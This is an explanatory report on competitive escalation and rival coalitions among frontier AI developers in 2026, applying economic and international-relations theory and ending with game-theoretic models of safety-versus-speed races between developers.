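# Competitive escalation among AI developers and the rival coalitions it can provoke

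## What counts as an aggressive move and a rival coalition

Competitive escalation among AI developers is the exchange of costly moves and countermoves between the companies that build the most capable AI models. For example, a company may buy up scarce chips, cut a rival off from a product it relies on, or pay for a campaign against a rule it dislikes. Others may respond alone or form a rival coalition, in which they pool money, supply, technology or political effort in a way that limits the company that moved. It is hard to tell whether a move provoked a coalition, or whether the company would have done better to hold back, mostly because so much happens in this industry each week that almost any event comes soon after some other event.

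An aggressive move is a costly action meant to gain an advantage by weakening rivals. This definition leaves out much of what AI developers do, including most releases of new models. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, lists 12 large models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 over the year to that date. A better model also takes customers from rivals, but it does so by giving customers something they want. Reserving chips is different, because the buyer may benefit partly from leaving rivals short of them. The distinction isn't always clear, since a developer with fast-growing sales needs chips whatever its rivals do, and a single contract can both meet that need and keep chips from rivals.

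### The developers and the parties they depend on

The main American frontier developers (the companies training the most advanced models) in late 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ended November with about $50 billion of annualized revenue (its recent sales pace projected over twelve months), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude and sells mainly to businesses, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, an account of the prospectus Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public.

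Google builds the Gemini models and designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Meta uses AI mostly to strengthen its advertising and social media businesses, as International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* notes, and sells less of it directly to other firms. SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, maker of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. Grok has lagged behind its rivals, and SpaceX makes its AI money mainly by renting data-center capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026).

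So competitors rent to each other, and companies are similarly entangled all the way up the supply chain. Nvidia is the dominant seller of the processors that train AI models, and it also owns stakes in OpenAI and in Musk's AI business. Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, warns that Nvidia could favor the companies it partly owns when chips run short, though she knows of no public evidence that it has. Nvidia's largest customers are trying to rely on it less. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes Google, Microsoft and Meta all developing their own chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips for the chip designers. Anthropic says it depends on TSMC for advanced chips, and according to its prospectus, TSMC has at times failed to meet demand.

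Cloud companies, which own the data centers and rent them out, are unusual in being both partners and rivals of AI developers. Anthropic's prospectus describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The article reports that customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. It also reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $23 billion. Those investments give them limited control, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its strategic partners mainly non-voting shares and its founders 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters. The cloud companies could instead put pressure on Anthropic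 through its supply of chips and its access to customers.

Suppliers depend on developers too. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), from a German investor site, estimates that up to 45 percent of the order backlog at Oracle, a cloud company, could depend on OpenAI. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that SpaceX drew 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. A supplier that relies this heavily on one developer has a strong reason not to join a coalition against it.

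Governments buy AI systems, regulate them and decide which data centers get permits. The headline of Roytburg's (2026) article *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* describes the extreme case: "The government can shut it down."

### What a company can secure, and for how long

Most of these contests are over lock-in, a position that rivals, customers or governments can undo only with great difficulty. Companies seek it in compute, markets and policy.

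In the AI industry, "compute" means computing power, including the chips, buildings and electricity it requires. Developers secure it by contract years ahead. According to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Such contracts can keep capacity from rivals because factories and power plants take years to build and moving work between providers is slow and expensive. But they restrict the buyer at least as much as they restrict its rivals. Many are non-cancelable, so the buyer must pay even for capacity it doesn't use, with stated exceptions. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports that the main exception, in an amended filing of 10 November, lets Anthropic leave its minimum-spend deals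 with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. OpenAI has made no public filing, so outsiders mostly can't tell which commitments it could leave.

Compute also loses value quickly. A draft paper, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five or six in their accounts. The estimate of physical wear deserves some caution because it rests partly on one anonymous Google engineer. If the one-to-three-year figure is roughly right, chips bought in 2026 will confer little advantage by 2029, and only a claim on new deliveries will hold its value. Even then, new chips may not provide usable capacity. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity with power and permits, and Musk said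 in October that electricity and cooling now held SpaceX back more than chips did, according to Standart's *Войната за изкуствения интелект става по-жестока от войната за Космоса* (2026).

Markets look easier to lose. The case for lasting advantage is that businesses spend months fitting a model into their software, train their staff on it, and then accept a worse deal rather than start over. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* judges this kind of customer lock-in the likeliest outcome, but it assumed that model capabilities were leveling off, which proved wrong. Kahn reports that most of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that the company has been offering discounts to move them into multi-year deals with fixed minimums. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* adds that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent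 quarter came from models less than six months old. That figure shows how often a developer has to win the same business again, but not that customers are leaving, since many of them presumably moved from one Claude model to the next.

Leading AI developers face competition from open models, which anyone can download. These models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there. A company can evidently keep most of the revenue in a market, at least for a while, after most of the usage has gone elsewhere.

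In policy, a company can seek a favorable rule, a government contract, or a federal rule that overrides state law. A statute binds every rival at once, and it is durable because repealing it takes a new majority. Favor with a particular administration is much less durable. In February 2026, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and two courts have since disagreed on the matter.

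### Four kinds of response

News reports often run together responses that have different causes and do different damage.

A single rival may match an aggressive move. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September, with no pooling of resources among rivals. The company that moved first loses some of its advantage, and the rival pays for its own response.

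Suppliers more often hedge, dealing with several competitors to avoid depending on any of them. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest partner, but it also rents computing power to Anthropic, sells Claude to its own cloud customers, and builds its own models and chips. This weakens OpenAI's leverage over Microsoft, but Microsoft still earns money from OpenAI and need not intend to harm it.

A coalition needs pooled effort and a common purpose, but the purpose tends to be assumed in reports. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* applies the word to pairs such as Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic, but a supplier and a customer would trade even without a common rival. Mint's *Cracks are appearing in OpenAI’s dominant façade* sets a deal between Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia against OpenAI's dominance. Microsoft sells computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both had a commercial reason to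 sign up a large customer, though the deal may well have hurt OpenAI. Calling the three a coalition against OpenAI would require some sign that they meant to hold it back, such as a shared plan or a sacrifice that none of them would otherwise have accepted.

Backlash comes from people who don't compete with the mover, such as residents, voters, regulators and judges. Opposition to data centers had become an election-year issue in the United States by late 2026, according to Morningstar's interviewer, and SpaceX is under orders to retire its last temporary gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, by July 2027. Unlike the other responses, backlash can spread to companies that didn't provoke it. A county's ban on new data centers applies to every company, so the one that caused the anger may suffer less than a rival that hasn't built there yet. The categories can also overlap, as when several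 rivals start funding the residents' campaign and form a coalition within the backlash.

### Worse off than what?

A move backfires when it leaves the mover worse off than holding back would have. People often confuse this with being worse off than before the move.

Suppose a developer holds 40 percent of a market just as a rival prepares a better product. The developer signs an expensive contract for chips, improves its service, and ends the year with 35 percent. Without the contract it would have ended with 28 percent, so the move gained it seven points even though its share fell by five. Whether the move was profitable depends on what the contract cost. If each point is worth $1 billion in profit and the contract cost $5 billion, the developer is $2 billion better off than if it had not signed. If the contract cost $9 billion, it is $2 billion worse off. A company can also grow after a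 move and still have hurt itself, because it would have grown faster by doing nothing.

Nobody can observe the 28 in a real case. A Wall Street Journal chart, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), puts OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, at about 20 percent in January 2026, nearly 60 percent in the weeks after it launched GPT-6 in September, and the mid-30s since. OpenAI's share rose if measured from January and fell if measured from September, but neither comparison shows what any one of its moves achieved. A missed target doesn't show this either. OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue ran nearly 20 percent below its own outlook, but an outlook reflects what managers hoped for, and the Journal's sources blamed a cool reception for the company's next model, GPT-6.2, in which no rival coalition played a part. Comparing the two companies' revenue directly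 is also risky because they have historically calculated it in different ways, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

How a move looks also depends on when someone judges it. A chip contract that runs to 2033 can look ruinous in its second year but still look shrewd three years later.

### Three tests for a provoked response

Judging a move therefore means knowing which responses it caused. A response that would have come anyway hurts the mover in both versions of history, so it drops out of the comparison. Three tests help to sort the cases:

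1. Did the response follow the move?
2. Did the responders name the move as their reason?
3. Would they have acted anyway, for profit?

The order of events can usually rule out a claim that one move provoked another, but it can't prove one. Even ruling a claim out takes some care, because a rival that hears of a contract in advance may respond before the contract is announced.

Stated reasons count for more, though companies choose them with an audience in mind. A firm that joins others against a competitor has good legal reasons not to say so. Firms may also use a rival's behavior as an excuse for something they already wanted to do. When Musk, a bitter opponent of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, leased a giant data center to Anthropic in May 2026, many saw the deal as an alliance of enemies. Musk said he agreed to it because Anthropic's safety commitments had "impressed" him. Steven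 Boykey Sidley, a columnist at Daily Maverick, points out that the data center had spare capacity because Grok never attracted the users Musk had counted on.

That last detail belongs to the third test, which is the hardest to run and usually the most informative. The best evidence that a move provoked a response is that the responder gave up money it would have kept if it had cared only about its own sales. US courts look for a similar sacrifice when a monopolist refuses to deal with a competitor. As Jing explains, the plaintiff must now show that the monopolist gave up profitable business only to harm the rival. A move is less likely to have provoked the response if the responder had planned it beforehand, or if firms that the move didn't affect behaved the same way.

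The price cuts of 2026 show how the tests can give different results. Anthropic's cut came two months after OpenAI's, so the order fits. Meeting the second test would require a statement from Anthropic linking the two. On the third, Anthropic had reason enough to lower its prices even if OpenAI had not, though OpenAI's cut may well have made it do so sooner. The price of processing text with AI had already fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar figures reported by Yeni Şafak. Open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, and the Chinese developer Moonshot was selling a model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

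## What economics and international relations predict

Economics and international relations both have theories about when a bid for advantage makes others give way and when it makes them fight back or join forces. Industrial economists, who study how firms compete, assume that all parties want profit and work out the best reply to each move. Scholars of international relations assume that states fear for their survival and have no higher authority to turn to. Neither group had AI developers in mind, but both identify who would gain from responding, and so who would probably have acted even without a provocation.

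### Why committing first can pay

Suppose a company warns that it will flood a market with cheap output if a rival enters. The rival has reason to doubt the warning, because flooding the market after it enters would hurt them both. The warning works only if the company has already done something that makes flooding the market its best choice. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (working paper 1979, journal version 1980), Dixit modeled how an investment can do this.

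In the model, each unit of output needs capacity, which costs r, and labor and materials, which cost w. A newcomer deciding whether to make one more unit counts both costs, but an established firm that has already paid for its capacity counts only w, because it can't recover r. The established firm will therefore produce more after the newcomer arrives than it would if neither firm had already built capacity. A newcomer who understands this expects a lower price and a smaller market share, and may stay out.

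The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms would hold idle capacity to scare off entrants. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit traced that result to a threat the firm wouldn't want to carry out if a rival entered. In his own model, no firm builds more capacity than it would use. But Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000) found in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* that idle capacity can deter entry when plants take time to build and firms then compete on price. AI data centers take years to build, so this model may be more relevant to AI developers.

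Deterrence isn't always worth its cost. Lecture slides on Dixit's model, also titled *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, sort the possible outcomes by how well the newcomer would do:

- If the newcomer would lose money even against a firm that had committed to nothing, the established firm can ignore it.
- If the newcomer would profit even against the largest capacity the firm would really use, nothing will keep it out, and the firm should pick the capacity that serves it best in a shared market.
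- Otherwise some level of capacity is just large enough to keep the newcomer out. If a monopolist would have built that much anyway, deterrence is free. If not, the firm has to weigh the cost of overbuilding against the cost of company, and sometimes it does better to let the rival in.

When demand or costs are uncertain, letting a rival enter the market becomes more attractive to an established firm, because the firm would need even more capacity to be sure of keeping rivals out.

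A non-cancelable compute contract can serve as a commitment of Dixit's kind only if the developer cannot recover the money. If it can rent out its unused chips, each chip it uses still costs it the rent it could have charged. SpaceX already rents chips to competitors, and the easier such deals become, the less a large contract commits a developer.

A large commitment can also lead a rival to make a larger one. *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1996) extends Dixit's model with fixed costs that a firm can avoid by shutting down. An entrant can then commit to so much capacity that the established firm's best reply is to leave. To prevent this, the established firm typically has to build less at the start, and the higher its avoidable costs, the less it can build. So a developer with high running costs should be less confident that size will protect it than a developer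 without them.

### When rivals give way and when they hit back

How rivals respond depends largely on what the firms are competing over. When one company plans to sell much more, the price falls, and its rivals usually sell less because each extra unit earns them less. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes. When one company cuts its price, its rivals usually do best to cut theirs too, and economists call these choices strategic complements. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) studied firms that meet in several markets and found that this distinction partly determines whether aggression in one market benefits or harms a firm through its rivals' behavior in another.

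Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole built a well-known classification on it in 1984. They asked whether an investment makes the investor tougher, meaning that it will compete in a way that lowers rivals' profits, or softer. Crossing this with the two kinds of response gives four pieces of advice for a company whose rivals are going to stay in the market:

| | Rivals do the opposite (substitutes) | Rivals respond in kind (complements) |
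|---|---|---|
| Investment makes the investor tougher | Invest heavily: the "top dog" | Hold back: the "puppy dog" |
| Investment makes the investor softer | Hold back: the "lean and hungry look" | Invest heavily: the "fat cat" |

The teaching page *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* describes the reasoning behind the "top dog" strategy as "Make a commitment to be TOUGH, so our rivals will be SOFT." A company using the "puppy dog" strategy stays small because acting tough would provoke its rivals to fight. A company trying to keep a newcomer out altogether wants to look tough however rivals tend to respond.

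In the "fat cat" case, a company with many captive customers earns less from all of them when it cuts its price to win new ones, so it tends to keep prices high and leave room for competitors. Customer lock-in can therefore make a market more comfortable for rivals. Rasmusen (2001), in notes on the 1984 article, points out that the argument relies on an unstated assumption that rivals can't reach those captive customers. This assumption fits AI developers poorly while customers can leave as easily as most of Anthropic's can. It would fit better if multi-year deals became common.

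How rivals respond when an AI developer expands may depend on whether they compete in quantities or in prices. While chips are scarce, capacity limits what anyone can sell, and a developer that reserves more of it might expect others to sell less. If capacity becomes plentiful, developers are left to compete on price, and one price cut will tend to bring another. Bulow and colleagues found that when firms answer aggressive moves in kind (strategic complements), established competitors will invest less in fixed costs than they otherwise would, whereas earlier work on keeping out entrants had stressed excess capacity. The same chip contract could therefore make sense in a shortage but start a price war in a glut.

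von Ungern-Sternberg (1999), in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs*, objects that the neat division holds only if the investment changes the investor's own behavior and has no direct effect on how the rival would respond to any given action. Without that assumption, the division between substitutes and complements breaks down. This is a serious problem for applying the table to compute. A company that takes the last available chips changes its own costs and its rivals' costs at once.

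### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, studied moves of this second type. The traditional worry about dominant firms was predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals quit and then raises prices. Few firms can be sure of recovering such losses, and a large firm loses money faster than its small victim. Making rivals' production more expensive avoids most of these problems. A rival sells less as soon as its costs rise, so the dominant firm can raise its price or market share even if nobody leaves the market. The dominant firm doesn't need larger financial reserves than its rivals, and it can often make the move irreversible. Salop and Scheffman conclude that threats to raise rivals' costs are more credible than threats to cut prices.

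The move pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant firm's own average cost. They model a dominant firm surrounded by many small ones, and for that case the condition is

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / [1 + ε / (η(1 − σ))]

where ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), ε measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, η measures how strongly the small firms expand when it does, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. Take a firm with 60 percent of the market and set ε and η both to 1. The right side is then about 0.29, so the firm can afford to spend up to 29 cents per unit of its own output for every dollar it adds to its rivals' costs. If customers can't easily do without the product and ε is only 0.2, the limit rises to 67 cents. Moves against rivals' supply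 are therefore most attractive where customers have nowhere else to go.

A firm can raise its rivals' costs in many different ways. In the Klor's case, a larger competitor allegedly got suppliers to stop selling to a small store. A mandatory product standard can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it. Advertising campaigns and research races can also work if less efficient rivals have to match the spending. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) applied the theory to "overbuying," in which a firm buys more of an input than it needs. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes an even plainer case from 1914, in which the aluminum producer Alcoa allegedly paid electric utilities to withhold power from its rivals, without buying any power from the utilities itself.

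Higher costs don't always hurt rivals. If the industry is hard to enter and customers can't cut back much, a rule that raises every firm's costs can raise prices by even more, so that every firm gains. Salop and Scheffman note that such a move excludes no one. It also gives rivals no reason to combine against the company behind it, so the objections are left to customers, who pay the higher prices.

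Economists and lawyers disagree about how far courts should go with this theory. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, base a legal doctrine on it. Liebeler replies that the US Supreme Court had moved away from protecting individual competitors and towards requiring proof of harm to competition in the market as a whole. The dispute matters because almost anything a successful company buys becomes a little more expensive for everyone else, which can make an aggressive move hard to tell from ordinary business.

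### A commitment that provokes a merger

An example invented for this report illustrates the question of coalitions with three identical firms that sell the same product. The price is 150 − Q, where Q is their total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each sells 30 units at a price of 60 and earns 900.

If one firm now commits in advance to selling 60 units, perhaps through binding delivery contracts, the other two do best to cut back to 20 units each. The price falls to 50, the leader earns 1,200, and the followers earn 400 each. The commitment has to cover sales, not just capacity. If the leader had merely paid in advance for 60 units of capacity and had no other costs, it would then want to sell only 52.5 units, which is Dixit's point about idle capacity.

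The followers might respond by merging. Say that this cuts their unit cost by s, through shared research or better terms from suppliers. The merged firm then sells 30 + s/2 units, the price is 60 − s/2, and the leader earns 1,800 − 30s. Profits compare as follows with those in a market where nobody had committed:

| | First firm | Other two together |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment, no merger | 900 | 1,800 |
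| No commitment, merger, s = 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| No commitment, merger, s = 30 | 900 | 3,600 |
| Commitment, no merger | 1,200 | 800 |
| Commitment, merger, s = 0 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Commitment, merger, s = 30 | 900 | 2,025 |

If the merger doesn't reduce costs, it raises the followers' combined profit by 100 when the leader has committed and lowers it by 200 when the leader hasn't, so the commitment provokes the merger. But the merger also raises the leader's profit from 1,200 to 1,800, because the merged firm sells 30 units, down from the 40 the two followers sold. If the merger cuts costs by 30 per unit, it raises the followers' combined profit by 1,225 with the commitment and by 1,800 without it. They would merge in either case, and the commitment makes merging less valuable because they have fewer units on which to save.

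Without the commitment, the followers profit from merging once the saving per unit, s, exceeds about 3.6. The commitment therefore changes their decision only when the saving is smaller than that, and the leader then earns at least 1,690. A merger that saves more than 20 per unit leaves the leader with less than 1,200, but the followers would have merged even if the leader had held back, and the leader would have faced them with a smaller share. If the followers merge, the leader earns more by committing than by holding back at every saving below 30. At 30, the merged firm produces for free and the leader earns 900 either way. In this model, the mergers that only the commitment makes worthwhile never hurt the leader, so a backfire needs another cause.

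### Why coalitions are hard to build

The loss of 200 in the example is a case of the merger paradox, which Salant, Switzer and Reynolds analyzed in *Losses from Merger* (1980; journal version 1983). Firms that merge stop competing with each other and cut their output to raise the price. Outsiders respond by selling more, which pushes the price partway back down. With identical firms, constant unit costs and a straight demand line, the merging firms lose unless at least 80 percent of the industry joins, and two merging firms lose if even one other firm remains.

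A merger can greatly benefit the firms left out of it. In the example, the outsider's profit rises from 900 to 1,600 even though the merger doesn't reduce costs. Salant and colleagues observe that firms may gain more by staying outside than by joining, which makes it hard to say how a coalition would start. *Mergers among leaders and mergers among followers* (Heywood and McGinty, 2007) confirms that excluded firms still benefit when some firms move before others and when costs rise with output.

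The commitment made a merger worthwhile because the leader doesn't expand when its followers merge. *Multi-Firm Mergers with Leaders and Followers* (Atallah, 2015) shows that a leader's output doesn't depend on how many followers it faces. In the example, the leader stays at 60 units, so no firm raises output and brings the price back down. This works only if no other follower remains. If there were three followers, two that merged without reducing their costs would lose 50 in profit. A coalition against a committed leader is therefore most likely in a market with very few firms, such as frontier AI.

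The 80 percent rule overstates how hard it is to merge profitably. Atallah cites a review in which 25 to 50 percent of real mergers were unprofitable, a poor record but much better than the theory implies. Cost savings explain part of the gap. According to *Mergers in stackelberg markets with efficiency gains*, large enough savings can remove the advantage of staying out of a merger, at least where some firms lead and others follow. Faulí-Oller and Escrihuela-Villar (2007), in *Mergers in Asymmetric Stackelberg Markets*, found that followers can also gain from merging when they are inefficient enough, because leaders then respond by reducing output. Costs that rise steeply with output help too, but Heywood and McGinty consider the required steepness unrealistic for firms that all choose output at the same time. For two of ten such firms to gain from merging, the cost of an additional unit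 would have to rise more than 22 times as steeply as the price falls.

### Moves that can backfire

Two developers can form a rival coalition without merging, for example by sharing a supply of chips while still competing for customers. They then don't cut their output, so the leader gets no windfall. Suppose that in the three-firm example the followers set up a joint supply that lowers each one's unit cost by 10. The committed leader's profit falls from 1,200 to 800. But the leader's commitment also makes this coalition less likely, because the joint supply is worth 289 to the two followers when the leader has committed and 650 when it hasn't. The difference again arises because the commitment leaves the followers producing less, so they save less from a lower unit cost.

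Raising rivals' costs is riskier for the mover. Suppose no firm commits to an output, and one firm buys up the cheapest supply, so the other two must pay 40 per unit instead of 30. The mover's profit rises from 900 to 1,225, before subtracting what it paid for the supply, and each rival's profit falls from 900 to 625. Building a joint supply that returns their cost to 30 is now worth 550 to the two rivals combined. Before the move it was worth nothing, because their cost was already 30. Once the joint supply is running, all three firms earn 900 again, and the mover is worse off than if it had held back, by the amount it spent. If the joint supply is cheaper than the old one, the mover loses more.

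Whether the move backfires overall depends on how quickly rivals recover. The mover gains 325 in every period until they do. If it spent 500, it comes out 475 ahead when rivals need three periods to recover, but loses 175 when they need only one. In AI, the time it takes to build factories and power plants protects the mover by delaying that recovery, while a rival with spare capacity to rent out speeds it up.

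A commitment can go wrong even without a coalition. If two of the three firms commit to 60 units, each expecting to lead, the price drops to 30 and no firm makes a profit. Either of them would have made 400 by holding back. A commitment can also go wrong if customers value the product less than expected. If the price is 110 − Q, a firm that alone committed to 60 units earns 400, the same as if it hadn't committed. If demand is any weaker, it would have done better to wait.

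### When competitors spend the prize

In some contests, firms compete for a fixed prize, such as a government contract or a favorable rule, by spending money they don't get back. The economist Gordon Tullock's model of such a contest gives each firm a chance of winning equal to its share of the total spending. If the prize is $100 and two firms spend x and y dollars, the first firm's expected profit is 100x/(x + y) − x. It should keep spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar, which happens when 100y/(x + y)² = 1. The second firm faces the same choice, so each spends $25. Together they spend $50 competing for the $100 prize, and each has an expected profit of $25.

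With four firms, each spends 18.75, for a total of 75, and expects to gain only 6.25. Economists call this loss of the prize's value to competitive spending rent dissipation. Each firm's spending is rational, since spending less on its own would make it more likely to lose the prize, but all four would be better off if they agreed to spend half as much.

As in the market, firms that pool can end up worse off. If two of the four firms combine and bid as one, three bidders remain and each expects to gain 11.1. The partners share that sum, which is less than the combined 12.5 they would have made separately, while the expected gain of each outside firm rises from 6.25 to 11.1. With only three firms to start with, however, two that combine raise their joint expected gain from 22.2 to 25. The model treats all spending as waste, which is reasonable for campaign money but much less so for research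 that improves a product. It also leaves out any danger that the firms share, which some models of AI races include.

### Fear, threat and alliances

Companies may also respond to what they fear a competitor will do next, and the best-developed ideas about this come from the study of states. A state that strengthens its army to feel safe may alarm its neighbors, who can't tell whether it plans to attack. They arm as well, and everyone ends up less safe. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that its severity depends on whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and whether attacking is easier than defending. The dilemma nearly disappears when defensive preparations are both recognizable and effective. But if they look the same as offensive ones and attacking is easier, even states that only want to keep what they have are tempted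 to strike early.

In Jervis's theory, buying compute during a shortage is close to the worst case. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a huge order is meant to serve customers or to keep chips from rivals, and whoever orders first gets the chips. A cautious developer would then order early because others might. When supply can expand quickly, ordering first gains little, and the same order should alarm no one. Critics of the theory object that most weapons serve both offense and defense, so the distinction reveals little about intentions. The objection also applies to chips, because the same order can both serve customers and keep supply from rivals.

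Jervis also described two opposite ways to misread a rival. A state that mistakes a rival's fear for greed may threaten it, which makes the rival arm faster when restraint would have calmed it. The opposite mistake is to show restraint toward a greedy rival, which encourages it when threats might have stopped it. A developer deciding whether to hold back has poor information about which kind of competitor it faces, since either kind would buy chips.

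Stephen Walt argued in 1985 that states combine to balance against the most threatening state, whereas an older theory held that they balance against the most powerful one. He identified four sources of threat: overall strength, geographic nearness, offensive capability and aggressive intentions. His favorite evidence was the Cold War, when the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union but attracted more allies because fewer states felt threatened by it.

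Walt's four sources of threat apply fairly well to companies. Strength corresponds to money, talent and computing power, and nearness to overlap in products and customers. Offensive capability is the power to cut others off from something they need, and intentions can be inferred from how a company has treated competitors. If Walt's theory carries over, a giant that sells to everyone should provoke less opposition than a smaller company that has just cut off a rival. The weak point is measuring intentions. After a coalition forms, it is easy to conclude that its target had seemed aggressive, so a fair test has to judge the threat from what people said and did beforehand.

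Threatened states don't always balance. Very weak ones tend to bandwagon, or join the stronger side, because resisting wouldn't change the outcome and joining might spare them. Others pass the buck, leaving someone else to confront the danger. In the 1930s, France and Britain each hoped that others would bear the burden of stopping Germany. Alliances can also drag their members into fights they didn't choose, as happened in 1914. A supplier that depends heavily on one developer, as Oracle may depend on OpenAI, could be drawn in the same way if that developer started a costly fight.

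Free-riding is a problem for alliances even after they form. Suppose that four companies would each gain 100 if someone blocked a fifth company's move, and that blocking it costs 150. Together they would gain 400, but none of them would pay 150 alone. If two split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead, while the two that did nothing each come out 100 ahead, so every company would rather let others pay. The problem eases when one company has much more at stake than the others. A rival that stood to gain 200 would pay the whole 150 itself, and the move would be blocked even though no coalition had formed.

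### How firms differ from states

A threatened firm can sell itself to the leader. In the three-firm example, the leader and one follower earn 1,600 between them while separate and 1,800 if the leader buys the follower, so there is a price that both would accept. *Big fish eat small fish* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2001) identified a leader buying a follower as the profitable kind of two-firm merger in such markets, and Atallah extended the result to a leader that buys any number of followers. According to a review of 130 studies that Atallah cites, the owners of an acquired company usually do well, while the buyer's shareholders roughly break even. A conquered state loses nearly everything, so giving in to the strongest party is much more attractive for a threatened company than for a threatened state. Some of the coalitions that balance-of-threat theory predicts should therefore never form,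 because their most likely members will have sold shares to the company they were supposed to oppose or signed supply deals with it.

Ordinary revenue also discourages companies from balancing against a rival. It would be very strange for a state to arm its enemy, but a cloud company that rents chips to a competitor collects revenue and may gain more from the competitor's success than it loses. Hedging should therefore be common among suppliers, and real balancing rare. When a company does give up profitable business to weaken a rival, this is stronger evidence of fear than a similar sacrifice by a state, because states routinely spend money on defense.

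Finally, companies are subject to a government, so they can take a competitor to court or complain to a regulator and need not form coalitions to defend themselves. Antitrust law also restricts how they may combine. A merger of two leading developers would face review, and rivals who jointly refused to deal with a third could be sued, as the companies accused of boycotting Klor's were. But US law largely protects companies that lobby together, even when they aim to hurt a competitor. If AI developers do form coalitions against one another, the law gives them good reason to start with joint lobbying.

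## Models of races and exclusion among AI developers

Economic models of AI developers usually include the risk of a disaster that would ruin the winner of the race along with everyone else, a risk that most industries lack. In most of these models, the aggressive move is to go faster, which takes business from rivals and also puts them in more danger. One recent model is instead about when a company that sells AI to its competitors would profit from serving them badly.

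### Cutting corners to finish first

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes it as a model of a static race in which developers choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed.

Suppose n teams are racing to build AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each then chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to its caution, and a team gains only if it wins and its AI is safe. If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, each team does best to choose a caution of 1/n. At that level, the benefit of making a win slightly safer is balanced by the lower chance of winning. The risk of disaster is then 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent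 with three and 80 percent with five.

Now suppose every team can see every other team's skill. The runner-up would give up nearly all its caution for a chance of winning, so the most skilled team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. With two teams, the lead averages one third, and the average risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. With five teams, the lead averages one sixth, and the average risk is 83 percent.

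In this example, the race gets more dangerous when there are more teams and when teams know more about each other. Knowledge increases the danger here because each team chooses only once and so cannot respond to what the others do. Models that allow responses lead to a different conclusion.

### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human intellectual work. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, writes their payoffs as

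Leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of the AI, π is the probability that it turns out safe, S is the follower's share of the value (less than half), I is the leader's investment, and D is what a disaster would cost each player.

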